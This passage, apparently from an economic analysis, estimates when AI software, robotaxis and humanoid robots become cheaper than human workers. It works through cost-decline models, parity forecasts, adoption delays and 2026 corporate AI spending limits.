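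Those sales helped robotaxis in turn. In a Waymo post reprinted in CleanTechnica's *6th Generation Waymo Driver Launches into Life* (2026), head of engineering Satish Jeyachandran attributes part of the saving on the company's newest lidar to the spread of affordable lidar in consumer cars.

### Waymo's cheaper hardware and continuing losses

That newest lidar belongs to Waymo's sixth-generation system, which began driving without safety drivers in February 2026. Electrek lists 13 cameras (down from 29), four lidars (down from five) and six radars. It puts the expected cost at under $20,000, excluding the vehicle, which is less than half the cost of the previous system. *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware*, from newmobility.news, attributes the same figure to the company. Waymo's post mentions lower costs but gives no price, so $20,000 is best treated as a target rather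 than an audited cost.

If the previous system cost $40,000, the new one saves about seven cents per mile driven. That is small compared with the $1.25 per mile for a driver, but a fleet of 20,000 such cars would cost $400 million less to equip. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo intends to reach that size by the end of 2027. Waymo had about 2,500 cars in February 2026 and 4,000 in October.

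Waymo's ridership has grown too. It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and about 400,000 paid rides a week in early 2026. By September it was giving 357,000 a week in California alone.

Waymo is still very unlikely to be profitable. Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of a division called Other Bets. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that this division had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier. Dividing the loss by Waymo's 50 million miles gives $41 a mile. Waymo's own loss is smaller, because the division contains other businesses, but running the cars could hardly account for most of it. Research and expansion into new cities probably cost far more.

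These are fixed costs, so Waymo has a minimum viable scale, just as a vision system does. Suppose its research, expansion and head-office costs come to $4 billion a year, about half the division's current rate of loss. If Waymo charged the taxi's $3.38 per paid mile and its cars cost $1.96 per paid mile, each paid mile would contribute $1.42 toward those fixed costs. At 25,000 paid miles per car each year, Waymo would need around 113,000 cars to cover the $4 billion.

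Waymo seems to charge much more than that. Electrek gives a figure of $5.72 a kilometre (about $9.20 a mile), which appears to be what riders pay. At that price Waymo would need only about 22,000 cars, close to its plan for the end of 2027. But it would have to fill five times as many cars without cutting its fares, which may be difficult given the empty miles in California.

In 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion by selling shares and borrowed another $5 billion. Outsiders are funding its losses, which suggests they expect the service to become profitable, but this does not show that a robotaxi already costs less than a driver when all costs are included.

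### Cheaper cars in China and cameras at Tesla

Chinese companies have lowered the price of the whole vehicle further. Baidu announced in 2024 that its RT6 robotaxi would cost about $28,000, including the self-driving equipment. Over 300,000 miles that is nine cents a mile, against 20 cents for the robotaxi in the table. The 11-cent saving is small next to an American driver's pay per mile, but it is nearly half the pay per mile of a driver who costs $5 an hour.

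KrASIA says Baidu has moved away from lidar, which would explain some of the low price. But Baidu evidently hasn't abandoned lidar in its robotaxis, since Hesai lists Baidu's robotaxi service among the customers that placed new orders for robotaxi lidar.

Pony.ai said in November 2025 that its newest robotaxis were covering their own costs in Guangzhou. Each car was completing 23 rides a day, a similar number to Waymo's cars in California, and bringing in 299 yuan (about $42) a day, or less than $2 a ride.

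That income is about $15,000 a car each year, while the robotaxi in the table costs $49,000 a year to run. For Pony.ai's claim to hold, its cars, charging, cleaning and insurance must together cost less than a third of that. This is plausible where vehicles and labour are cheap. But profit per vehicle leaves out research and head-office costs, and success in one busy city doesn't show that the same car would pay for itself elsewhere.

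Tesla has tried to avoid the cost of lidar by using cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2019 that "anyone relying on LiDAR is doomed". In February 2026, most of Tesla's robotaxi service was still supervised by staff in the cars or in vehicles following behind, while Waymo was operating without drivers in six cities. If the price of sensors were what held robotaxis back, Tesla should have had a clear advantage. Electrek argues that safety, rather than cost, was preventing Tesla from expanding.

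The comparison doesn't prove that Tesla needs lidar, since the two companies also differ in software, experience and where they choose to drive. Cameras might eventually be enough. But by the table's figures, giving up every sensor and the computer saves seven cents a mile, while keeping a supervisor in the car costs $1.25 a mile. If lidar allowed a company to remove that supervisor even a few months sooner, it would be worth buying at almost any price it has ever sold for.

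## Projecting when the cost will cross the threshold

A machine that costs too much this year may become cheap enough to use in three years or in thirty. To estimate the date of cost parity, a forecaster needs today's cost ratio and how fast it is falling. Two simple rules describe how costs fall. Moore's law relates the fall to time, and Wright's law relates it to the total number of units made.

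### Two rules for falling costs

Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now apply his name to any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × (1 − *d*)^*t*

*C*₀ is the cost today, *d* is the yearly fall and *t* is the number of years. Setting the cost equal to the deployment threshold *H* gives the waiting time until parity:

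*t* = ln(*C*₀ / *H*) / −ln(1 − *d*)

*C*₀/*H* is today's cost ratio. If the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, the denominator is ln *f*.

If a digital task costs 900 times as much with AI as with a human worker, and the AI's cost falls tenfold each year, the two costs will be equal in ln 900 / ln 10, or about three years. If a robot costs five times as much as a worker and gets 10% cheaper each year, reaching parity takes ln 5 / −ln 0.9, or about 15 years. The digital task reaches parity about 12 years sooner, even though its initial cost gap is much larger.

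A mistake in the starting ratio also matters far more for the robot. If both ratios were twice as high, the digital task would reach parity less than four months later, but the robot would take almost seven more years. Wage growth of 3% a year would shorten the robot's time to parity from 15 years to 12, but the digital task's by only two weeks.

The engineer Theodore Wright proposed the other rule in 1936, after studying aircraft production. In Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative output *Q*, the total number of units made so far:

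*C*(*Q*) = *C*₀ × (*Q* / *Q*₀)^(−*b*)

*Q*₀ is cumulative output today. Each doubling of *Q* lowers the cost by the same percentage, the *learning rate*, which equals 1 − 2^(−*b*). If the learning rate is *λ*, the number of doublings needed for parity is

ln(*C*₀ / *H*) / −ln(1 − *λ*)

At a learning rate of 20%, the robot's cost would reach the threshold after 7.2 doublings of cumulative production, so manufacturers would have to build about 150 times as many robots as they have made so far. The date depends on how quickly they build them.

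| Yearly growth in cumulative output | Years until the robot reaches parity |
|---|---|
| 20% | 27 |
| 39% | 15 |
| 100% | 7 |

The two rules agree when cumulative output grows 39% a year. If output grows steadily, Wright's law, like Moore's, produces a steady yearly fall in cost, so it is hard to tell from past data which rule is right. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes an earlier comparison in which Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

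Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production speeds up or stalls. If orders for the robot nearly stopped, Moore's law would still predict a 10% fall in cost every year, while Wright's law would predict almost none. Under Wright's law, the robot becomes cheaper than workers only if somebody buys a great many robots while they still cost more. It is unclear what should count as output for language models, so most studies measure how much the cost falls per year.

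### The price of a fixed score

Epoch AI took the scores of leading models on six benchmarks and tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each score. Prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 a small model called Phi 4 scored higher for 12 cents. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would persist.

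These are prices per token, and reasoning models use many more tokens per question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark. It multiplies the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer between April 2024 and November 2025, then estimates how fast that cost fell for models with the same score. Its main estimates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The last two columns of the table apply these estimates to the task that starts at 900 times the human cost.

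| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price | Wait for parity | Wait across the 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 5.3-fold | 4.1 years | 2.8 to 7.6 years |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS Mock AIME) | 11.7-fold | 2.8 years | 2.1 to 4.1 years |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 4.7-fold | 4.4 years | 2.0 years to never |

Software repair is the closest of the three to paid work, but its estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its confidence interval includes no price decline. The averages also combine very different rates of decline for easy and hard questions. On the science benchmark, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

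Gundlach and colleagues separated the causes by looking at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of computing. On the science questions, the 5.3-fold fall is the product of a 3.2-fold gain from better algorithms, a 1.4-fold gain from cheaper hardware and a remaining factor of about 1.2, which probably reflects shrinking profit margins. In mathematics, the gains from algorithms and hardware were almost the same as on the science questions, but the remaining factor was 2.5.

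Margins can't shrink forever, so a long forecast should leave out the price declines that come from shrinking margins. Without them, prices fall about 4.6-fold a year on both benchmarks, and the task that needs a 900-fold drop in cost reaches the threshold in around four and a half years.

Some of the rest is cost shifted from running the model to training it. A developer can spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, often by *distillation*, which means training the small model on a larger one's answers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the computing per answer tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much computing for training. The user saves money, but the developer has a larger fixed cost to recover.

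All these figures describe the price of something AI could already do. Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. If each year's record started at three times the previous year's cost and then became five times cheaper every year, each new ability would take about eight months longer to reach parity than the one before. METR's software tasks showed no such rise relative to human cost, so the rise may be specific to benchmarks where models gain extra points through long reasoning.

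Estimates from 2026 show costs falling at a similar or faster rate. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI put the fall at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Its example was FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, where a score of about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. After allowing for a higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. By September 2026, a new Epoch AI analysis by David Roodman and Lynette Bye put the fall at 13-fold a year. At that rate, the 900-fold task would reach parity in two years and eight months. The first model to match people on ARC-AGI-1 started from an even worse cost ratio and reached parity in little more than a year.

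*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a much slower decline, with token prices taking 1.10 years to halve for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. At the faster of these rates, the 900-fold task would take almost 11 years to reach parity. But the models in each tier improve over time, so the price of a token from an economy model falls more slowly than the price of a fixed ability. A forecast of parity for a particular task should use the rate for a fixed ability.

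The fall in cost may slow. Epoch AI suggests that models below some size may not make good general agents, however well developers distil them. Distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of dependable work may be falling more slowly than the price of a given benchmark score.

### Cheap hardware and scarce computing

Another measure of the fall is how soon an ordinary computer can do what the best models do now. Epoch AI, in a text preserved by Longterm Wiki, puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. Over three years of constant use, such a card costs about 10 cents an hour before electricity. The lag in real work may be longer, since developers often tune small models for benchmarks. Larger open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January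 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Prices can also rise for a while. *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* (Tangermann, 2026) described AI companies raising prices and limiting use in spring 2026 because data centres could not keep up with demand. Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run OpenClaw, a popular outside agent, on their flat monthly fee and charged for that use by the token instead. For those subscribers, the cost of a task could have risen many times over in a day, though the model was the same.

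Token prices kept falling despite the squeeze. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from the payments company Ramp showing that firms paid 41% less per token in September than in March, a 2.9-fold fall at an annual rate. Public price indexes were still dropping in October (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). But the rent for AI chips rose during the year (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*).

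Tokens can get cheaper while chips get more expensive if each chip produces more tokens. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Providers may also have accepted lower margins or sold more of their cheaper models. A trend based only on the spring or only on the autumn of 2026 would be misleading, so it is better to fit the rate to several years.

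### Robots and their parts

Comparable price records for robots are hard to find. The average price of about $30,000 per industrial robot leaves out most of the installation cost. It also mixes small arms with large ones, so it can fall just because buyers choose smaller models. Nobody can calculate a reliable learning rate for installed robot cells from this data.

The next best evidence is how quickly other manufactured goods have become cheaper. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) collects cost and price records for 66 technologies. The table converts some of its estimates into yearly falls and shows how long a fivefold fall would take at each rate.

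| Technology | Average yearly fall | Years for a fivefold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cookers (US) | 2% | 80 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 4% | 40 |
| Cars (US) | 8% | 20 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 16 |
| Transistors | 39% | 3 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 2 |

A robot has a lot in common with a car, so it is fairly optimistic to assume that its mechanical parts will get 10% cheaper each year. Its electronics can get cheaper much faster, as lidar did. But the records are not adjusted for quality, and a car that costs the same as last year's model but lasts longer is in effect cheaper.

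Batteries, which matter for mobile robots, have a better record. The average price of a lithium-ion pack fell from over $1,100 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $137 in 2020, or about 19% a year, according to BloombergNEF's surveys. In 2022 the surveys recorded their first price increase, because lithium and other materials had become more expensive. Building more factories does not lower the price of raw materials and may raise it.

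Actuators, the motors and gears that move a robot's joints, are among the main costs of a humanoid. Any estimate of their learning rate is very uncertain, because manufacturers publish few prices and an actuator for a toy is not comparable with one that must lift boxes for years.

Humanoid robots have become much cheaper. *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree sold its humanoids for an average of about $85,000 in 2023 and $25,000 in the first nine months of 2025. Gross margins rose over the same period, so Unitree was not simply selling at a loss. But *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (CnTechPost, 2026) describes the lower price as a way to win market share. Some of the fall in the average also comes from a change in products, because Unitree began with a full-size humanoid in 2023 and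 added a smaller, cheaper one in 2024.

The learning rate calculated from these two prices depends on assumptions about sales. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that the company sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025. If 10 of those were sold in 2023, the learning rate is about 13%, but if 100 were, it is about 20%. A robot that costs five times the threshold would need nearly 12 doublings to reach it at the lower rate and about seven at the higher one. Unitree also sold 33,294 four-legged robots, which share much of the same technology, and including them would change the learning rate again.

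A humanoid's selling price also leaves out much of what it needs to do a person's work. The buyer may still need better hands, software for the job, safety equipment, spare parts and somebody to deal with falls. Hernández Dalas concludes that Unitree's figures show a serious hardware business but do not yet justify using humanoids in industry. Until enough factories publish what a working humanoid costs them per finished task, the price trend shows only what the machine costs, not what it would cost to replace human labour with it.

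### Why the slowest part takes over

Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a method that halves the computing needed to answer a question can reach every customer the same day. A better robot arm doesn't improve the arms already in factories, and each new one still needs materials, shipping and an engineer to install it.

The computing cost of a digital task is the number of tokens it uses, times the computing per token, times the price of computing. Halving any one of these halves the cost, and halving all three cuts it to an eighth. A robot's cost, by contrast, is the sum of the costs of its parts, so making one part cheaper saves money only on that part.

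The $100,000 robot cell consists of $30,000 for the arm and $70,000 for everything else. If the arm gets 20% cheaper each year and the rest only 3%, the total falls by 8.1% in the first year. A forecaster who extended that rate would expect the cell to cost $20,000 after 19 years, but it would actually take 41. By the tenth year, the arm costs about $3,200 of a total of $55,000, and the total is falling by only 4% a year. From then on, the cell's cost depends almost entirely on installation and the other costs that fall slowly.

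Farmer and Lafond mention the same pattern in solar power, where the costs of mounting, wiring and other items fell more slowly than the cost of the modules. It also happens within digital hardware. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in 2026.

Some costs may hardly fall at all. If part of the machine's cost, *F*, stays fixed while the rest falls by a share *d* each year, the waiting time becomes

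*t* = ln[(*C*₀ − *F*) / (*H* − *F*)] / −ln(1 − *d*)

The machine never reaches parity if *F* is at least *H*. The table gives the wait for the two earlier examples with different floors.

| Cost that never falls, as a share of the human cost | Digital task | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.3 years | 21 years |
| 90% | 4.0 years | 35 years |
| 100% or more | Never | Never |

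For digital work, the time a person spends checking the output usually sets the minimum cost. Checking delays parity only slightly unless it costs nearly as much as doing the job, but it limits how far the cost can fall afterwards. For instance, a forecast that puts the cost ratio for GDPval's tasks below 0.24 would overstate buyers' savings unless software takes over the checking.

### When better software makes a cheap robot useful

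Projecting from the trend in hardware prices can also give a date that is far too late. Better software can suddenly increase how much work a machine does, which lowers the cost of each task even if the machine costs the same to own.

Suppose a factory buys a humanoid robot for $25,000, borrows at 8%, spends $5,000 a year on upkeep and replaces the robot after three years. The robot costs about $14,700 a year. If it runs two shifts at a tenth of a person's speed, it produces a fifth of one worker's yearly output, so replacing a full worker costs $73,500 a year. The ratio of that cost to the cost of a $45,000 worker is 1.6. If new software raised the robot's speed to half a person's, the same robot would produce one worker's full output for $14,700, and the ratio would fall to 0.33. Hardware would have to get 10% cheaper each year for 15 years to produce the same fivefold fall.

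Robotaxis are a partial precedent, because software good enough to drive without a safety driver saved far more per mile than cheaper lidar did. Better software could also save more than cheaper hardware for robot arms and humanoids that are mechanically able to do more than anyone can yet program them to do. A forecaster who looked only at hardware prices would not anticipate those savings.

The main uncertainty is how much of the remaining obstacle is software. An update will not make a good garment worker out of a robot whose fingers can't feel cloth slipping, or whose gears wear out after a few months of lifting. There would also be few robots to update. Unitree's 5,632 humanoids, running two shifts at half human speed, would do the work of about as many people. Replacing a million workers would take nearly 180 times as many robots.

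Building more humanoid robots would lower their cost. Going from 5,632 robots to a million is about 7.5 doublings, which at a 20% learning rate would make each robot 81% cheaper. So if software made humanoids useful, their price might fall much faster than it did when factory demand was low.

### From one date to a range

Farmer and Lafond tested the reliability of such forecasts on the 53 technologies they selected for having a clear record of getting cheaper. For each technology, they went back to past dates, estimated the trend from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. They then compared 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

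Their model treats cost as a random walk with a trend. A surprise in one year, such as a shortage of materials, permanently shifts the starting point for the next, so errors accumulate. The average squared error grows roughly in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*² / *m*

where *τ* is how many years ahead the forecast looks and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The *τ* comes from the accumulated surprises and the *τ*²/*m* from having misjudged the trend. With five years of history, the second is already the larger of the two beyond a five-year forecast. Good and bad years also tended to come in runs, which about doubled the squared errors.

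The model predicted the size of the forecast errors well. Forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that technologies tended to improve a little more slowly than forecast. Forecasts were better when they used a longer history, so it is usually a mistake to use only the last two years.

Farmer and Lafond's test left out 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear power, which got more expensive. Their results therefore show how dependable a downward cost trend is once it exists, but not whether a young technology, such as a new kind of robot, will have one.

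The same method can turn the robot's 15-year wait into a range of dates. Suppose 15 years of records show its cost falling 10% a year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were more erratic. Their data suggest that, for a technology improving at this rate, the yearly change typically differs from the trend by about 10%. These figures give the following chances that the robot costs less than the worker.

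| Years from now | Chance that the robot is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 5 | under 1% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 15 | 48% |
| 20 | 71% |
| 30 | 89% |

The central estimate for parity is 2042, and the middle 80% of the probability falls between about 2036 and 2058. The range is lopsided because a trend slower than expected delays parity by more years than a trend faster by the same amount brings it forward. If the robot's price were as erratic as that of solar modules, which strayed from trend by about 15%, the wait from the end of 2026 would range from 7 to 55 years.

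Even that range assumes a steady wage, an accurate starting ratio and no sudden jump in software. A 3% annual chance of a fivefold software jump like the humanoid's, independent of hardware prices, would raise the chance of parity within ten years from 15% to more than a third.

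## Allowing for firms that pay more than a worker costs, or wait

Even if robots reach cost parity in 2042, factories will not all buy them that year. Some will have bought earlier because a robot does something for them that a worker can't. Others will wait because they expect next year's robot to be cheaper.

### The cost of buying too early

A firm that buys a machine gives up the interest its money could have earned, and the machine loses value as it wears. If new machines are getting cheaper, it loses value for that reason too. The yearly cost of owning it is roughly

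*K*(*r* + *d* + *g*)

where *K* is the price, *r* the interest rate, *d* the share of value lost to wear and *g* the rate at which the price of new machines falls. At 8% interest and 10% wear, a $100,000 machine costs $18,000 a year when prices are steady. If prices fall 20% a year, it costs $38,000.

Adding the rates slightly overstates the cost. After losing a tenth of its value to wear and a fifth of the rest to falling prices, the machine is worth $72,000, so the exact cost is $36,000.

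The firm bears this loss even if it never plans to sell the machine. By waiting a year, it would pay $80,000 instead of $100,000, earn interest in the meantime and have a newer machine. It would give up only a year's saving on labour. If that saving is $30,000 and prices are steady, the firm should buy now. If prices are falling 20% a year, it should wait roughly a year, until the machine costs about $79,000.

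A forecaster who ignores falling prices will expect firms to buy too soon. The error, in years, is

ln[(*r* + *d* + *g*) / (*r* + *d*)] / −ln(1 − *g*)

| Yearly fall in price | Yearly cost of a $100,000 machine | Delay before buying makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18,000 | None |
| 5% | $23,000 | 4.8 years |
| 10% | $28,000 | 4.2 years |
| 20% | $38,000 | 3.3 years |
| 50% | $68,000 | 1.9 years |

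A faster fall makes it more expensive to buy early but shortens the delay, because the price soon drops far enough to justify buying.

The rate *g* has to be the rate at which everything the firm buys, taken together, gets cheaper. For the robot cell whose arm gets 20% cheaper each year and whose other parts get 3% cheaper, *g* is about 8%. The yearly payment used earlier for robot cells covered interest and wear but not falling prices, so parity dates based on it may be a few years too early.

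A firm that rents software by the token has much less reason to wait. If an attempt at entering an invoice costs 50 cents this year and 25 cents next year, the office can pay 50 cents now and still get the lower price later. The provider owns the chips, and its fee already includes their loss in value, so the office can compare the fee directly with the clerk's wage.

A firm may still gain by delaying the work of fitting the software to its needs. Suppose connecting a model to the firm's records costs $50,000 now but will cost $20,000 in a year, when a better model is available. Waiting saves $30,000 plus interest, so the firm should wait if using the software during that year would save less than that.

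### Tractors and electric motors

New technologies often spread slowly. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, cite a study of 265 innovations, most of which took 15 to 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. Economists often blame these delays on frictions, such as a lack of information or resistance from people who would lose out. Manuelli and Seshadri tested whether frictions were needed to explain why American farmers adopted tractors slowly between 1910 and 1960.

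The price of a mid-size tractor was about the same in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, but farmers bought tractors much faster in the later period. An earlier study of the Corn Belt concluded that in 1929 only half the farmers who should have owned a tractor did.

But later tractors were better machines, and labour had become more expensive. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so higher wages made horses less attractive.

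Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers rent tractors and horses freely and always choose the most profitable combination. A tractor's rental price in the model includes the expected fall in its value. Given actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model reproduced the slow start and later acceleration of tractor adoption without any frictions.

This doesn't prove that frictions were absent, since a model that included some might fit as well. But it shows that slow adoption can be consistent with farmers making sensible decisions. Before concluding that firms are neglecting a profitable machine, a forecaster should check whether the machine is good enough, and local wages high enough, to make it profitable.

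Factory electrification was slow partly because owners already had working equipment. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving American factory machinery in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened. The share took about two more decades to reach half.

A steam engine drove a factory's machines through long shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor brought only modest gains. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. Owners had little reason to abandon sound factories for these benefits. David attributed roughly half of the 1920s acceleration in manufacturing productivity to the spread of motors on individual machines.

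Suppose a steam factory costs $50,000 a year to run and an electric one costs $40,000, and building either adds $30,000 a year. A new firm should choose electricity, because the total is $70,000 a year rather than $80,000. But a firm that already has a steam factory can keep using it for $50,000 a year, so it should wait until the old factory wears out or the new one becomes much cheaper.

Office work may need similar rebuilding before AI saves much. In the McKinsey discussion that Estrada reported, senior partner Lari Hämäläinen said the bigger challenge was redesigning work to use the time agents free up. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, compared American electrification with Britain's and saw signs that computers might also lead to faster productivity growth after a long delay.

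### When a machine is worth more than the wage

The deployment threshold equals the cost of a worker, *H*, only if the worker's result is as good as the machine's. If the machine's result is worth *V* more to the buyer, the threshold rises to *H* + *V*.

Speed is the easiest advantage to price. Suppose an online shop loses $2,000 for every hour its website is down. An engineer who charges $120 an hour would take two hours to fix it, so the failure would cost the shop $4,240, including the engineer's $240 fee. An AI agent that charges $300 would fix it in 15 minutes, for a total of $800. The agent's fee is higher, but the shop could pay up to $3,740 for the agent without losing more than it would with the engineer.

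The agent might also be available at three in the morning, when no engineer is on duty. If the only suitable specialist is booked for six weeks, the cost of using them includes the cost of the delay. Better quality can also justify a higher price if it prevents expensive mistakes or increases sales.

For most work, though, firms seem reluctant to pay much extra for quality. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* reports that a month after its launch, Claude Fable 5, which cost about twice as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on its models. The economist who compiled the figures called this a new upper bound on what businesses would pay.

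A buyer may pay far more for a result that nobody else has delivered. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found the attack in about 60 hours. The work cost about $100,000 at the prices Anthropic charges developers.

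The attack roughly halved HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it cut the estimated work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but doubling the keys to restore their security would have removed much of HAWK's appeal. Wetmore (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that HAWK's designers withdrew it from consideration.

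The model cost nearly $1,700 an hour, far more than a cryptographer would, but comparing hourly rates is misleading because the reviewers had not found the attack. For a standards body, the relevant comparison is between $100,000 and the cost of approving a weak scheme and replacing it once it is in use.

We don't know whether a person could have found the attack for less. At $150 an hour, $100,000 would pay for about four months of a specialist's time. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack combined well-known tools and that too few people have studied problems of this kind. A specialist might have found it in four months, but a suitable one may not have been available.

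The $100,000 figure also comes from a single project that succeeded. A buyer who expected one in four such projects to succeed would have to budget $400,000 per discovery, plus the cost of checking.

The attack on HAWK was easy to check because anyone could run it on a weakened version. Anthropic's other main result, an improved attack on a reduced form of the AES cipher, also cost about $100,000 in computing. The model found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic estimates that checking it and preparing the paper took several hundred hours. At $150 an hour, 300 hours would add $45,000 to the cost.

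### From maximising tokens to limiting them

Company spending on AI in 2026 is weaker evidence than it first seems that firms pay more for AI than for people and then reconsider. Bryan Catanzaro, for example, told Axios in April that an Nvidia team's computing cost more than its staff. Om.co's *With AI, Headline isn't the story* (2026) objects that the team does advanced model research, while most companies use AI for things like customer support and payroll. The team's computing bill is therefore a poor guide to what most companies spend.

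That spring, many technology companies encouraged "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

Some companies ranked employees by how much AI they used. 龙's *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实* reports that Meta staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some had agents do hours of pointless research to climb the rankings. Amazon shut down its ranking after employees gamed it with throwaway tasks, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026).

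Uber used up its annual budget for AI coding tools in about four months. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported in June that the company had limited each employee to $1,500 a month per tool.

Other firms set limits too. *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流* (张, 2026) lists AT&T, Meta and Walmart among them, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* describes new budgets at Microsoft. Apple cut the daily allowance for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October, according to *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers* (Blake, 2026).

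The table shows how much of a software engineer's time some of these limits would buy at $120 an hour. The Apple row assumes 21 working days a month.

| Employer | Limit per employee | Engineer's time it would buy per month |
|---|---|---|
| A large US aerospace manufacturer | $250 a month | 2 hours |
| A large drug company | $500 a month | 4 hours |
| Uber | $1,500 a month per tool | 12.5 hours |
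| Stripe and Workday | about $2,000 a month | 17 hours |
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | 35 hours |

An engineer works about 170 hours a month, so one tool used up to Uber's limit would pay for itself by saving about 7% of an engineer's time. Apple's lower allowance would need to save about a fifth. These limits don't imply that AI now costs more than the people using it.

Most firms spend very little on AI. The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* gives June figures from the payments company Ramp. The $7,500 figure is for the top 1% of firms, while the median firm spent $11.38 per employee.

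Spending in that top group fell from $7,976 in July to $7,205 in August, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). Ramp suggests that summer holidays may explain part of the fall. It raised its July estimate from about $7,400 after more transactions came in, and the August figure could change in the same way.

### Total spending and cost per task

A company's AI bill is the number of tasks multiplied by the average cost of each. A $1 million bill could pay for 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each or a million tasks at $1 each. If a person would charge $600 for each of the expensive tasks and $3 for each of the cheap ones, a company using AI for the expensive tasks wastes $400,000, while one using it for the cheap tasks saves $2 million.

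Bills can therefore rise while AI becomes better value. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. Together, these changes would make the total bill 2.75 times as large. Some of the extra tokens were used for more tasks and some for more computing on each task, so the bill alone can't show whether the cost per task rose or fell.

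Uber's figures also don't show whether its total use went up or down. In August its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that four times as many employees were using the most advanced AI tools and that the cost per token had fallen. He credited changes such as reusing text the model had already processed and choosing a different default model.

According to Blake, AT&T reported cutting the cost of advanced AI tasks by up to 56% by sending requests to cheaper models when they were good enough. This number is more useful because, if quality stayed the same, it means the cost ratio improved regardless of the total bill.

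### What the limits show

A firm may have good reason to limit AI use even when AI is cheaper than its workers overall. Suppose an engineer's first $500 of tokens each month saves ten hours, worth $1,200, and the next $1,000 saves another five hours, worth $600. The full $1,500 saves $1,800 of labour, but the last $1,000 costs $400 more than it saves, so the firm would do better to stop at $500.

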